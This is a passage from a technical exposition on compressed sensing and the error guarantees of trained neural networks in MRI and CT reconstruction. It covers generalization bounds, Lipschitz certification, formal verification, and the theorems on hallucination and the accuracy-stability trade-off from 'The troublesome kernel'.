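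They also proved that if A nearly preserves the length of every signal in the class with the list (2s₁, …, 2sᵣ), then ℓ1-minimization has an error bound of the same form as before, with the distance to the new class in place of σₛ(x₀). The condition on A becomes stricter as the number of scales grows and as the ratio of the largest sₖ to the smallest grows. It is δ < 0.62 for a single scale and δ < 0.16 for eight scales with a ratio of 4. The constants in the Euclidean bound also grow, as the fourth root of the product of the number of scales and the ratio. Both dependences are unavoidable for plain ℓ1-minimization, but Li and Adcock report that weighting the coefficients at each scale by 1/√sₖ removes the effect of the ratio.

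Li and Adcock then proved that random sampling can meet the condition. For one-dimensional signals and Haar wavelets, the number of samples needed in band k is, up to logarithmic factors and the dependence on δ, the sum

sₖ + Σ 2^(−|k−l|) · sₗ

over the other scales l. Each band must therefore supply about as many samples as there are nonzero coefficients at its own scale, plus a contribution from other scales that halves with each step away. The scan can also measure the lowest bands completely. Coarse wavelet coefficients are rarely sparse, and full sampling recovers them at a cost of one measurement each, with no constant or logarithm. A Gaussian matrix cannot do this, which helps to explain why Fourier sampling weighted towards low frequencies beats it on real images. The block of low frequencies that every fastMRI mask keeps follows the same logic.

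The signal class in this theorem is narrower than the set of all s-sparse images. It excludes images with far more fine detail than the sampling pattern allows for, however sparse they are overall, and the error bound for those images has a large second term. Checking the new condition for a particular mask is no easier than checking the ordinary restricted isometry property, which is the special case with a single scale.

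## Which steps of the proof fail for a trained network

The robust null space property depends only on the matrix A, so if A has it, it still holds when a trained network replaces ℓ1-minimization. But the proof also uses several facts about the output x̂ that follow from the minimization, and a network's output need not satisfy them.

| Ingredient of the proof | ℓ1-minimization | Trained network |
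|---|---|---|
| Signal class | All s-sparse vectors, with an extra term for other signals | A finite set of examples |
| Fit to the data | ‖Ax̂ − y‖₂ ≤ η | None built in, though a final correction can supply it |
| Size of the output | ‖x̂‖₁ ≤ ‖x₀‖₁ | No known limit |
| Property of A | Robust null space property | The same property, but the error need not obey the cone constraint |
| Scope of the result | Every signal in the class and every noise vector up to η | An average over a distribution |

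### An inequality for every reconstruction map

To see how much the minimization contributed, let x̂ be any vector at all, and write h = x̂ − x₀ as before. The comparison of ℓ1 norms then has one more term:

‖h_R‖₁ ≤ ‖h_S‖₁ + 2σₛ(x₀) + (‖x̂‖₁ − ‖x₀‖₁).

Combining this with the robust null space property, by the same algebra as in the classical proof, gives

‖h‖₁ ≤ (1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ) · (‖x̂‖₁ − ‖x₀‖₁ + 2σₛ(x₀)) + 2τ/(1 − ρ) · ‖Ah‖₂.

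This inequality holds for the output of any map, including a neural network. The map affects it through the excess norm ‖x̂‖₁ − ‖x₀‖₁ and through ‖Ah‖₂. For ℓ1-minimization, the excess norm is at most zero and ‖Ah‖₂ is at most 2η, so the inequality reduces to the classical bound.

The length of Ah is the easier one to control. A post-processing network uses y only in its first step, so its output may not fit the data. The iterative network that Genzel and colleagues tested follows each learned block with a gradient step that reduces the misfit but may not remove it. If the rows of A are linearly independent, the fit can be made exact by a final step that replaces x̂ with x̂ − A⁺(Ax̂ − y), where A⁺ is the pseudoinverse of A. For single-coil MRI, this step overwrites the network's k-space values with the measured ones at the sampled locations. Afterwards Ah = e, so ‖Ah‖₂ is at most η, half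 the bound that ℓ1-minimization guarantees.

This correction does not change the part of x̂ in the null space of A, so it cannot remove a false detail made up of unmeasured frequencies. Only a limit on the excess norm would rule out such a detail, and training does not provide one. The cone constraint came from comparing the output for a new scan with the true image behind that scan, whereas training only compares sets of weights on the example images.

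The excess norm of a single output has a computable upper limit. Let p be the smallest ℓ1 norm of any vector that fits the data to within η. The true signal is one such vector, so p ≤ ‖x₀‖₁, and the excess is at most ‖x̂‖₁ − p. However, finding p requires running ℓ1-minimization. The resulting error bound also keeps the term in σₛ(x₀), which is often too large to be useful for real images, and it still requires proof that A has the null space property.

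The three-column matrix shows what can go wrong. Suppose the training signals are all multiples of (1, 0, 0) or (0, 1, 0), and training finds the linear map that sends (y₁, y₂) to (y₁, y₂, 0). The training error is zero. If the signal to be recovered is (0, 0, 1) and there is no noise, then y = (1, 1), and the map returns (1, 1, 0), which fits the data perfectly. Here Ah = 0 and σ₁(x₀) = 0, but the excess norm is 2 − 1 = 1. With ρ = 1/2, the inequality bounds the ℓ1 error by 3, and the error vector (1, 1, −1) has an ℓ1 norm of exactly 3. ℓ1-minimization, which uses no training examples, recovers (0, 0, 1) exactly.

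### Samples in place of a signal class

In that example, the training signals were all 1-sparse, and so was the signal on which the map failed. The training signals also all belong to a narrower class, the multiples of the first two coordinate vectors, on which the map makes no errors. We can't tell from the training set which class is the right one. Proving a bound requires specifying the class, and for knee images nobody has a formal description that includes every injury and excludes every implausible picture.

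A Lipschitz constant can extend known errors on the training samples to nearby signals. Suppose the reconstruction map has Lipschitz constant L and A never lengthens a vector. If x₀ is within distance r of a training image, then without noise the error for x₀ is at most the error for that training image plus (L + 1)r. This worst-case bound holds on the balls of radius r around the training images, but these balls cover very little. Covering a unit ball in k dimensions takes at least 10ᵏ balls of radius 0.1, so the 34,742 training slices of the fastMRI knee data could cover a unit ball of at most four dimensions at that radius.

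An error bound of the form C · η is also too strict for most trained networks. It requires exact recovery at η = 0, and a network rarely reproduces even its training images exactly. Genzel and colleagues gave total-variation minimization the noise level as an input, so it could fit noise-free data exactly, but each of their networks applied the same map at every noise level. The strongest error bound one could hope to prove for such a network is ε + C · η, where ε is its largest error without noise.

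### Generalization bounds

Proven results in statistical learning theory limit how far the average error on new signals can exceed the average error on the training set, assuming that the training signals and the new ones come independently from the same unknown distribution.

Behboodi, Rauhut and Schnoor proved such a bound for a family of unrolled networks in *Compressive Sensing and Neural Networks from a Statistical Learning Perspective* (2020). The networks copy the iterative soft-thresholding algorithm, which solves a version of the ℓ1 problem. Each iteration takes a gradient step on the misfit and then moves every coefficient towards zero by a fixed amount, setting the smallest ones to zero. All layers share a learned orthogonal matrix Φ, which describes a basis in which the signals are sparse. A last step shortens any output longer than B, where B is an upper bound on the length of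 the signals.

Let M be the number of training signals and d the number of layers. With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the training set, every network in the family has an average error of at most its training error plus

8B · (√(N·m·log(2 + 8d(d + 3))) + N·√(log(e + 8ed)))/√M + B · √(128·log(4/δ)/M).

The theorem holds uniformly over networks, so it applies to whichever network Φ training produces. Its guarantee is only for the average over signals, and it assumes noiseless measurements.

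The bound depends on the number of layers only through a logarithm, whereas many earlier bounds for deep classifiers grew exponentially with depth. Its dependence on image size is much less favourable. For the knee images and ten layers, the first of the two added terms is about 2.8 million · B/√M. With 34,742 training images, this is roughly 15,000 · B, far above 2B, the largest possible error. Reducing the term to 0.1 · B would take nearly 10¹⁵ training images.

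Most of this comes from the size of Φ, which has about ten billion entries. *Generalization Error Bounds for Iterative Recovery Algorithms Unfolded as Neural Networks* (Schnoor, Behboodi and Rauhut, 2021) extends the analysis to networks with separate weights in each layer, learned step sizes and thresholds, or convolutional filters. If the step sizes are small enough, the added term grows like √(K·log d/M), where K is the number of learned weights. Otherwise, the constants can grow exponentially with depth. Convolutional filters help because K then depends on the size of the filters, not the image. Even so, for ten layers and only 1,000 learned weights, the theorem's constants give about 4B with the fastMRI training set, which is more than the largest possible error. Reducing this to 0.1 · B would take about 54 million images.

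Even a sharper theorem of this kind would limit only the average error, so a few signals could still have large errors. If the average error is 0.02 · B, at most one signal in ten can have an error above 0.2 · B, but the theorem gives no way to tell which ones. The framework of Schnoor and colleagues allows noisy measurements, but it averages over the noise too.

### Computing a Lipschitz constant

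The triangle inequality given earlier bounds the error by the sum of the noiseless error and L · η. The second term covers every noise vector of length at most η, which an average error cannot do. Even with a proven bound on the first term, a usable value of L would still be hard to find.

*Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks* (Scaman and Virmaux, 2018) proves that computing L exactly is NP-hard, even for networks with two linear layers and one layer of ReLUs between them. A ReLU is a unit that passes positive inputs unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. If we fix which ReLUs pass their input, the network is an affine map, and the largest factor by which it stretches a vector is easy to compute. L is the largest such factor over all the on-off patterns that can occur, and n ReLUs can have up to 2ⁿ patterns. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network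 Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) notes that approximating L within any constant factor is also NP-hard for three-layer networks.

An upper limit on L is easy to compute, because the Lipschitz constant of a composition is at most the product of the constants of its parts. For a linear layer, the constant is the norm of the weight matrix, meaning the largest factor by which it stretches any vector. For a ReLU layer, it is 1. Ten linear layers of norm 2, with ReLU layers between them, therefore give a limit of 2¹⁰ = 1,024. If the noise is 1% as long as the signal, using this limit for L makes the error bound L · η about ten times the length of the signal, which is too large to be useful.

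Unrolled networks easily reach such numbers. A gradient step on the misfit multiplies the current image by I − τAᵀA. When m is smaller than N, this matrix has norm at least 1 because it leaves the null space of A unchanged. If the norm is exactly 1 and the learned correction that each block adds to the result has a Lipschitz constant of 1, each block can double the difference between two images. Ten blocks can then multiply it by 1,024 again, not counting the noise that enters through y at every block.

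The product is usually far too large, because it is exact only if each layer maps the direction it stretches most onto the direction the next layer stretches most. Scaman and Virmaux trained small networks with two inputs, for which a grid search finds nearly the true constant. For a ten-layer network, the search found 17.1 and the product was 19,248. Their improved method, which treats consecutive layers in pairs, lowered the upper limit to 2,463. For AlexNet, an early image classifier, the product was 36 million and the improved estimate was 5.45 million. They did not establish how close either figure is to the true value.

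Semidefinite programming, a form of convex optimization over matrices, gives much tighter bounds on the Lipschitz constant. *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) reports bounds that almost equal the true constant for networks trained on MNIST, a collection of small images of handwritten digits. But the optimization problem grows with the size of the whole network. *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* (Abdeen, Kekatos and Jin, 2025) splits the problem into layerwise constraints, projects these onto random low-dimensional subspaces, and reports tests on data up to ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs.

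### Networks with a Lipschitz constant of one

One can also design the network to have a small L from the start, instead of estimating L after training. If every layer has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, so does the whole network. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) reviews ten years of such designs. One approach adds a penalty such as ‖WᵀW − I‖² to the training loss, which pushes each weight matrix W towards orthogonality but does not guarantee it. Another computes W from unconstrained parameters θ with a formula that always gives an orthogonal matrix, such as the matrix exponential of θ − θᵀ. A third keeps W orthogonal by updating it only within the set of orthogonal matrices during training. Orthogonal matrices are popular because they preserve length exactly, so the signal does not shrink from layer to layer.

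Attention layers, the main component of transformers, do not fit this scheme. They multiply the input by weights that depend on the input. Brau and colleagues explain that standard attention has no finite Lipschitz constant over all inputs, and they know of no transformer with certificates comparable to those of convolutional networks.

Most of this work concerns classifiers, which compute a score for each label and choose the label with the highest score. If the best score exceeds the second best by a margin M and the scores have Lipschitz constant L, then a perturbation of the input with length below M/(√2 · L) cannot change the label. With L = 1 and a margin of 0.5, this bound is about 0.35.

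These classifiers have recently become much larger. Most earlier systems had at most 32 million parameters, according to *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026), whose largest model has two billion. That model classifies 57.0% of ImageNet test images correctly, and for 41.2% the label is both correct and certified against changes of length up to 36/255, or about 0.14. A version trained for changes of length up to 1 classifies 41.0% correctly and certifies 22.4%. In a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels with values between 0 and 1, a change of length 1 spread evenly over all the values alters each one by less than one grey level out of 255.

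Segmentation, which assigns a label to every pixel, is a little closer to reconstruction. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) applies Lipschitz-constrained networks to segmentation and uses a parameter of the training loss to balance accuracy and robustness.

A reconstruction map with L = 1 is easy to design. Zero-filling single-coil MRI data never increases the distance between two measurement vectors, so following it with a 1-Lipschitz network gives L = 1 for the whole map. The noise then moves the output by at most η. But such a map cannot reconstruct two signals exactly if they lie further apart than their measurements, so the small constant limits accuracy. A certificate of this kind bounds only the change in the output. Brau and colleagues make the same point about classifiers, noting that if a model is confidently wrong about an image, the certificate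 guarantees that it stays wrong for all nearby images.

### Randomized smoothing and formal verification

Randomized smoothing gives certificates for a network of any design. For a classifier, it runs the network on many copies of the input, each with different Gaussian noise added, and takes a majority vote. The vote shares change slowly as the input changes, so a clear majority guarantees that the label stays the same within some radius of the input. The certificate applies to the voting procedure, not to the original network. It is also probabilistic, because a finite number of runs only estimates the vote shares, and higher confidence requires more runs.

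The analogue for reconstruction is to average the network's outputs over many noisy copies of y. If every output has length at most B and the added noise has standard deviation ς in each measurement, the averaged map has a Lipschitz constant L of at most 0.8 · B/ς, whatever the network. For this bound alone to guarantee that L · η is at most 0.1 · B, ς must be at least 8η. With the 17,178 measurements of the knee images, the added noise would have a typical length of about 1,050η, so the network would have to reconstruct from data with about a thousand times more noise than it is meant to withstand. A particular network may be more stable after averaging than the bound guarantees, but showing that would take a separate argument.

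Formal verification analyzes the original network. A verifier takes a set of inputs and a set of permitted outputs, and tries to prove that the network maps every one of those inputs to a permitted output. It writes the layers as a system of constraints and passes them to a solver. A complete verifier always finds either a proof or a counterexample, but for ReLU networks this problem is NP-complete. Incomplete verifiers replace the exact set of possible outputs with a larger convex set. They are faster, but sometimes find neither a proof nor a counterexample.

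Unlike smoothing or a Lipschitz constant, verification could in principle prove accuracy as well. For a fixed choice of the s positions where a signal may be nonzero, the inputs are all signals x of length at most 1 on those positions, together with all noise vectors e of length at most η. The difference Net(Ax + e) − x is itself the output of a ReLU network, so a verifier can in principle check whether its length is at most ε for all these inputs. Verifying this for every choice of positions would prove a worst-case error bound for these sparse signals at that noise level.

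The problem is too large for this to be done in practice. A single layer with 32 channels at the full resolution of the knee images has 3.3 million ReLUs, and there are far too many ways to choose the s positions to check them all. Brau and colleagues judge that complete verification is too difficult to use in real time on a network of interesting size, and that even incomplete methods are still too slow for such use. A verifier also needs a formal description of its inputs, which exists for sparse vectors but not for realistic knee images.

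### Convolutional networks as average-optimal estimators

Another way to get a guarantee would be to find a formula for the map that training produces and analyse it. *An analytic theory of convolutional neural network inverse problems solvers* (Nguyen, Do and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula that predicts the outputs of several convolutional networks quite closely.

They start from the map that training would ideally find, the one with the smallest average squared error. If the signals come from the training set, each with equal probability, and the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ in each measurement, this map is explicit. It returns a weighted average of the training images, in which each image x has a weight proportional to

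exp(−‖y − Ax‖₂²/(2σ²)).

As σ shrinks, the average approaches the single training image that fits the data best. The map therefore memorizes its training set, but real networks do not behave this way.

A convolutional network, however, cannot represent every map. It treats all positions in the image alike, and each output pixel depends only on a patch of the input around it. Nguyen and colleagues derived the best map under these two restrictions. In that map, each output pixel is a weighted average of pixels from all the training images, and a training pixel gets a large weight if the patch around it resembles the corresponding patch of the input. The output is a patchwork of pieces of training images and can look unlike any of them.

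The tests compared the formula with three kinds of networks, modified to obey the two restrictions exactly. Most used 10,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels, because the formula is slow to evaluate. The networks and the formula agreed to about 25 decibels or better, a root-mean-square difference of at most about 6% of the intensity range. For four-fold accelerated MRI, with 4,865 fastMRI knee slices reduced to 128 by 128 pixels, the difference on test images was between 3% and 4%.

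The formula describes a map that is optimal on average but can perform badly on rare signals. Suppose the unrestricted version is used with a training set of 1,000 images, of which 999 show the same healthy knee and one shows that knee with a small tear. Suppose also that the tear changes the measurements by a vector of length 0.1 and that σ = 0.05. If the torn knee is measured without noise, the torn image has weight 1 and each healthy image has weight e⁻² ≈ 0.135, so the healthy images together weigh about 135. The tear therefore appears in the output at less than 1% of its true strength. This output minimizes the average squared error, because measurements like these come far more often from a healthy knee plus noise. A map that chose the best-fitting training image would recover the torn knee exactly here but do worse on average.

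Extending an error bound from the formula to the network would also require an upper limit on the difference between their outputs over all inputs, but the experiments measured that difference only on samples. The agreement was weakest for measurements that are improbable under the training distribution, such as those of unusual images with little noise, and a worst-case bound has to include these. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that their formulas make it possible to analyze accuracy and stability theoretically, but they do not prove a bound on either.

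## Limits that the measurements impose on every method

Better training cannot remove every error. If two signals produce the same measurements, any reconstruction map returns the same output for both and must be wrong about at least one. The argument extends to signals whose measurements are close but not identical. The resulting limits apply to every reconstruction method, including ℓ1-minimization and trained networks.

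### A necessary condition on the measurements

Suppose that some map Rec satisfies the robust-recovery bound with constant C on a signal class. Take two signals x and x′ in the class whose measurements are at most 2η apart. The point halfway between Ax and Ax′ is then within η of both, so it could be a noisy measurement of either signal. Rec returns a single vector for it, and the bound places that vector within C · η of x and also within C · η of x′. By the triangle inequality,

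‖x − x′‖₂ ≤ 2C · η.

If the bound holds at every noise level, we can set η for each pair to half the distance between its measurements. The condition becomes

‖x − x′‖₂ ≤ C · ‖A(x − x′)‖₂ for all x and x′ in the class.

Rec no longer appears. If a class contains two very different signals with nearly equal measurements, no map has a good constant on it.

The condition is also nearly sufficient. Suppose it holds, and a map returns some signal in the class whose measurements lie within η of y. The map's error is then at most 2C · η, by the argument used earlier for the three-column matrix. A and the class therefore determine the best possible constant to within a factor of two, although such a map may take far too long to compute in practice.

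For s-sparse signals, the differences x − x′ are exactly the 2s-sparse vectors. The condition then means that A shortens no 2s-sparse vector by more than a factor of C, which is the lower half of the restricted isometry property of order 2s. Any method with a robust-recovery bound for all s-sparse signals needs this part of the classical hypothesis, whether it uses ℓ1 minimization or a neural network. With the three-column matrix and 1-sparse signals, A shortens some differences to 0.618 of their length, so every map has C ≥ 1/0.618 ≈ 1.62. The simple map from the earlier example achieves C = 3.24.

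The signals (0, 0, 1) and (1, 1, 0), which rule out any constant for the 2-sparse class, have the same measurements and are √3 apart. Rec returns the same output for both, and the distances from that output to the two signals add up to at least √3. At least one of the errors is therefore √3/2 ≈ 0.87 or more, even without noise. The midpoint (1/2, 1/2, 1/2) fits the measurements exactly and has an error of √3/2 for both signals.

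The most one can expect of a trained network is the weaker bound ε + C · η. The same argument then gives ‖x − x′‖₂ ≤ 2ε + C · ‖A(x − x′)‖₂, so signals with identical measurements can differ, but by at most 2ε.

### Detail transfer

*The troublesome kernel* (Gottschling, Antun and colleagues, 2020) analyzes what happens when a map accurately reconstructs signals whose measurements under A are nearly identical. Kernel is another name for the null space. The theorems below come from a later version of the paper, published in SIAM Review in 2025.

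The first theorem concerns an image x and a detail z, such as a small lesion, whose measurements Az have length at most δ. Suppose that Rec has Lipschitz constant L and reconstructs the image with the detail, x + z, to within δ. Then for every noise vector e of length at most δ, the output for the image without the detail satisfies

‖Rec(Ax + e) − (x + z)‖₂ ≤ (1 + 2L)δ.

The proof compares the outputs for Ax + e and A(x + z). These inputs differ by e − Az, which has length at most 2δ, so the outputs differ by at most 2Lδ. The output for A(x + z) was already within δ of x + z.

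If the detail has length 1, δ = 0.01 and L = 5, the output for the healthy image is within 0.11 of the image with the lesion, and therefore at least 0.89 from the healthy image. With L = 1, it is within 0.03 of the image with the lesion. A smaller Lipschitz constant forces the output closer to the wrong image because a more stable map responds less to the small difference in the data. The theorem also implies that if Rec reconstructs the healthy image well, it must lose the lesion.

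Gottschling and colleagues demonstrated this by training a network on 1,200 brain images from fastMRI and one further brain image with two additions: a Mickey Mouse shape, designed to lie in the null space of A, and a thumb, whose measurements are large. The images had 256 by 256 pixels, and the scan measured 20% of the Fourier coefficients. The network reproduced the altered training image accurately. When they removed the Mickey Mouse shape and kept the thumb, the reconstruction still contained the shape. This was inevitable, because the shape contributes nothing to noise-free measurements, so removing it did not change the network's input. When they removed both additions, the input changed, and the reconstruction contained the Mickey Mouse shape but not the thumb.

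A second experiment used computed tomography (CT) with 50 viewing angles, which gives 18,350 measurements of 65,536 pixels. The planted detail was the word "SIAM", adjusted so that its measurements were small but not zero. After pretraining on 25,000 images of ellipses, the network trained for 520 passes on 95 CT images, one of which contained the word. The version of that image without the word was not in the training set, and the network added the word when reconstructing it.

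The researchers designed both artificial details to be nearly invisible to A. The experiments confirm the mechanism, but they don't show how often a real lesion is this close to the null space. The null space is certainly large enough for this to happen, with 49,152 dimensions at 256 by 256 pixels and four-fold acceleration.

The second part of the theorem states that every family of networks contains one that transfers the detail. This is much weaker than it sounds, because the network in the proof has all its final weights set to zero and x + z as its bias, so it returns the same image for every input. Nothing in the proof suggests that training would find this network.

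### Hallucination within the signal class

In the next theorem, the map fails on signals of the kind it is supposed to handle. Suppose Rec reconstructs each image in a finite set T to within δ, and let z be a detail whose measurements have length at most δ/(4L). Then there are infinitely many signal classes containing T on which Rec fails almost everywhere outside T. If a random signal X from such a class belongs to T with probability at most q, then with probability at least 1 − q the output is within 2δ of X + λz, where λ is some complex number of absolute value 1.

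To build such a class, Gottschling and colleagues pick one image x′ from T and add many variants of it, each containing the detail multiplied by a different complex number of absolute value 1, plus a small correction. All the variants have nearly the same measurements as x′, so Rec returns approximately x′ for each and omits the detail. A hallucination in this theorem is therefore often a missing detail rather than an invented one.

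T may contain the test images as well as the training images, so a network with excellent scores on both sets can still fail on most of the class. This differs from ordinary overfitting. However, the theorem fixes the map first and then constructs a class on which it fails. That class consists of T and many copies of one picture with a detail added, and real knee images need not resemble it. The theorem still proves that good results on finitely many images cannot certify a map without further knowledge of the class.

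The second part of the theorem is that, for each of these classes, there is an algorithm that takes y and produces a network that reconstructs the signal to within δ. The algorithm uses a complete description of the class to identify which signal produced y, then returns a network that outputs that signal. This is possible because the small correction makes the variants' measurements slightly different, and the algorithm compares noise-free numbers exactly. Noise half as large as those differences would make it fail, by the midpoint argument. Gottschling and colleagues conclude that a training strategy has to include more information about the problem than a small error on a training set.

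They also prove that fitting the training data can lead away from the best map, meaning the one with the smallest worst-case error on noise-free data. Suppose that the class consists of (0, 0, 1) and (1, 1, 0), which both give the measurements y = (1, 1), and that the training set contains only the first. A network that fits it perfectly returns (0, 0, 1) for y, so its error on the other signal is √3 ≈ 1.73. The map that returns the midpoint has half that error, 0.87, on both signals.

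In reconstruction, the best output for given measurements y may be a compromise between several signals, and that compromise may not appear in any training pair. This cannot happen in the same way in classification, where each training label is a value of the function the network should learn.

### The accuracy-stability trade-off

The theorem on detail transfer takes a Lipschitz constant as given. If a map instead manages to reconstruct both signals of a nearly indistinguishable pair, its Lipschitz constant must be large. Suppose that the measurements of x and x′ are at most η apart and that Rec, given noise-free data, reconstructs each signal to within η. The two outputs are then at least ‖x − x′‖₂ − 2η apart, although the inputs are at most η apart. Hence

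L ≥ (‖x − x′‖₂ − 2η)/η.

For two signals at distance 1, this gives L ≥ 0.98/0.01 = 98 when η = 0.01, and L ≥ 998 when η = 0.001. Gottschling and colleagues state the result for the local Lipschitz constant, which covers only changes up to a given length from one input. If that length is at least η, the inequality holds at Ax and at every input in some ball around it.

Because the constant is large, small noise in the measurements can cause a large error in the reconstruction. The vector A(x′ − x) has length at most η, so it is a possible noise vector. Adding it to the measurements of x gives exactly the measurements of x′, and Rec then returns x′ to within η. If x′ is x with a lesion, this tiny perturbation makes the lesion appear in the reconstruction of x.

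A map can also satisfy the theorem's premises if it reconstructs x well but returns a quite different signal, x″, when the true signal is x′. The same inequality then holds with x″ in place of x′. This case matters when x and x′ are close together, because a map that performs well on one image and badly on a similar one is also unstable.

The inequality also limits how accurate a stable map can be. For a map with Lipschitz constant L, the errors in reconstructing x and x′ from noise-free measurements add up to at least ‖x − x′‖₂ − L · ‖A(x − x′)‖₂. If the signals are 1 apart and their measurements are 0.01 apart, the errors add up to at least 0.99 when L = 1 and at least 0.5 when L = 50.

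It does not follow that a small L is always preferable. Take this same pair and two maps. The first is exact on noise-free data, and its output moves in a straight line from x to x′ as the input moves from Ax to Ax′, so L = 100. The second always stays near the midpoint and has L = 1. Noise directed from one measurement vector towards the other produces these errors:

| Length of the noise | Error of the exact map (L = 100) | Error of the cautious map (L = 1) |
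|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.495 |
| 0.0025 | 0.25 | 0.498 |
| 0.005 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 0.505 |

Once the noise can reach 0.005, no map can guarantee an error below 0.5, because the midpoint between the two measurement vectors could then have come from either signal. The cautious map is close to optimal above this noise level and poor below it, so which of the two maps is better depends on how noisy the scanner is.

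Gottschling and colleagues observed the trade-off in an experiment adapted from Genzel and colleagues. They trained the same iterative network three times on 25,000 images of ellipses, adding no noise, a little noise or a lot of noise to the measurements. The scan measured about 17% of the Fourier coefficients. They then searched for worst-case noise on ten images, with a norm of up to 8% of the image's norm. The network trained without noise was the most accurate on clean data and the least stable. The one trained with the most noise was the most stable, but it failed to reproduce a word inserted into a test image. The other two recovered the word, although no training image contained text. The experiment illustrates the trade-off but is too small to show how large it is in practice, and Gottschling and colleagues consider how best to balance accuracy and stability an open problem.

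### Failures under random noise

Scanner noise is not chosen to equal the perturbation A(x′ − x), but Gottschling and colleagues prove that random noise can cause the same failure with nonzero probability. Because Rec is continuous, every noise vector in some small ball around A(x′ − x) also causes the failure. Any noise distribution whose density is positive everywhere gives that ball a positive probability.

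The probability may be extremely small. If 17,178 real-valued measurements carry independent Gaussian noise, the chance that the noise vector lands in any given ball with a radius of half the vector's typical length is below 10⁻²³⁰⁰. The full set of bad noise vectors can be far larger than one ball, for instance if only the noise in a single direction matters, but the theorem gives no way to estimate its size.

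The paper also states that, for any probability below 1, noise from some Gaussian distribution with a mean of length at most η causes the failure at least that often. The proof uses A(x′ − x) as the mean and a tiny variance, so the noise is a systematic error that happens to point in the bad direction, plus a little randomness. A further theorem covers matrices that keep some rows of a unitary matrix, as in single-coil MRI. For these matrices, the failure probability tends to 1 as m grows and the variance shrinks, but again only if the mean is close to a bad perturbation.

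Their experiments are more informative about ordinary noise. One used DeepMRI-net, a network for cardiac images that alternates learned blocks with corrections towards the measured data. With 33% of the Fourier coefficients and zero-mean Gaussian noise, the network removed a feature of the heart image and left a plausible picture. The other used AUTOMAP with 60% of the coefficients and noise whose mean was the worst-case noise computed for a different image. The output had severe artifacts that any radiologist would notice. So for AUTOMAP at least, noise computed to disrupt the reconstruction of one image can also disrupt that of another, and a fixed fault in a scanner could in principle produce an error in the same direction.

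### Why sparse signals are an exception

All these theorems assume a pair of signals that are far apart but have nearly equal measurements. For sparse signals, the conditions of compressed sensing exclude such pairs. If δ₂ₛ = 0.2, every 2s-sparse vector v satisfies ‖v‖₂ ≤ 1.12 · ‖Av‖₂. Two s-sparse signals whose measurements are 0.01 apart are therefore at most 0.0112 apart. If a detail turns one s-sparse image into another but barely changes the measurements, it must be tiny, so transferring it causes only a tiny error.

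This rules out a large instability caused by accuracy on two sparse signals, whatever the map. It doesn't rule out inconsistent performance. A network could still reconstruct one sparse signal well and return something absurd for its neighbour. For ℓ1-minimization, the robust null space property excludes this too. Gottschling and colleagues consider a signal x with σₛ(x)/√s ≤ η and apply the classical error bound to the measurements Ax′, treating A(x′ − x) as noise. They find

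‖x − x″‖₂ ≤ (C₁ + C₂ + 1)η,

where C₁ and C₂ are the constants of that bound for approximate sparsity and noise. With the values 4.19 and 8.47 from the earlier example, the distance is at most 13.7η. The theorem's lower limit on L is then never above 11.7, however small η is, whereas for a fixed distance it grows like 1/η.

The exception holds only when its conditions are met. In the three-column example, ℓ1-minimization returns (0, 0, 1) when the true signal is (1, 1, 0). Formally, this is the same as a detail transfer, because in both the map recovers one signal perfectly and also outputs it for another signal with the same measurements. Gottschling and colleagues do not count such cases as hallucinations, because (1, 1, 0) is not 1-sparse and nobody expected the method to recover it. That distinction may not help a radiologist looking at a wrong image. Gottschling and colleagues add, more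 informally, that errors of wavelet-based methods tend to look like wavelets and are easier to recognize than a false anatomical structure.

Real scans also tend to violate the uniform conditions, as the flip test showed, so error guarantees for MRI depend on a narrower class of images, such as those that are sparse in levels. Gottschling and colleagues cite several experiments in which sparse methods were susceptible to worst-case noise.

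### What the theorems assume about a trained network

These proofs apply to any map that meets their premises, trained or not, and a particular network may or may not meet them. For the trade-off theorem, one could search for suitable pairs of images directly. The slices in the fastMRI knee training set form about 603 million pairs, and for each pair a computer can divide the distance between the images by the distance between their measurements. Pairs with a large ratio would be dangerous if the network reconstructs both images well.

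Ordinary training sets may contain few pairs of images that differ only in a detail that barely affects the measurements. Two different knees usually differ in outline and brightness, which the low frequencies capture. Such a pair would be more like the same knee scanned with and without the detail, and hospitals do not scan a patient in both states on the same day. Gottschling and colleagues had to add such details to their images by hand.

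Detail transfer needs only one such image in the training set, but the network must also reproduce that image's nearly invisible detail. A network that has not memorized the image has little basis for reproducing the detail and will probably leave it out, in which case the theorem doesn't apply. Its reconstruction of the training image is still wrong, so the limit on accuracy remains even if the network is perfectly stable.

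Gottschling and colleagues also show hallucinations by existing networks on test images with no added noise. The networks include a baseline from the 2020 fastMRI challenge at eight-fold acceleration and one for optical microscopy. These examples show that hallucinations occur outside planted experiments, but they don't establish which mechanism caused them.

Two common remedies do not remove the mechanisms. Forcing the output to fit the data does not remove a false detail in the null space. Gottschling and colleagues judge that training on several sampling patterns does not help either. A scan that uses one of those patterns still has that pattern's null space. Taking more measurements, or restricting the signal class with justification, would change the condition itself.

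### Ill-conditioned problems without a null space

In deblurring, there are at least as many measurements as pixels and A has full rank, so noise-free data determine the image exactly. But blurring weakens fine detail so much that very different sharp images can have almost the same blurred version. *To Be or Not to Be Stable, That Is the Question* (Evangelista, Loli Piccolomini and colleagues, 2025) analyses the trade-off for such problems.

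They describe a map by the two constants in the weaker bound, ε + C · ‖e‖₂. Here ε is the largest error on noise-free data, and C is the smallest value for which the bound holds for all signals in the class and all noise vectors e whose length is at most a chosen limit. They call a map stable at that limit if C < 1.

Let e be a noise vector that turns the measurements of one signal in the class into those of another. The two signals then differ by A⁺e, where A⁺ is the pseudoinverse, and the triangle inequality gives

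C ≥ (‖A⁺e‖₂ − 2ε)/‖e‖₂.

If the class contains all images, we can choose the least favourable noise e. Applying the pseudoinverse of A to this e gives a vector 1/σ times as long, where σ is the smallest singular value of A. For σ < 1, the map can then be stable only for noise of length at most 2εσ/(1 − σ), which is about 0.002 when σ = 0.01 and ε = 0.1. Halving ε halves this limit.

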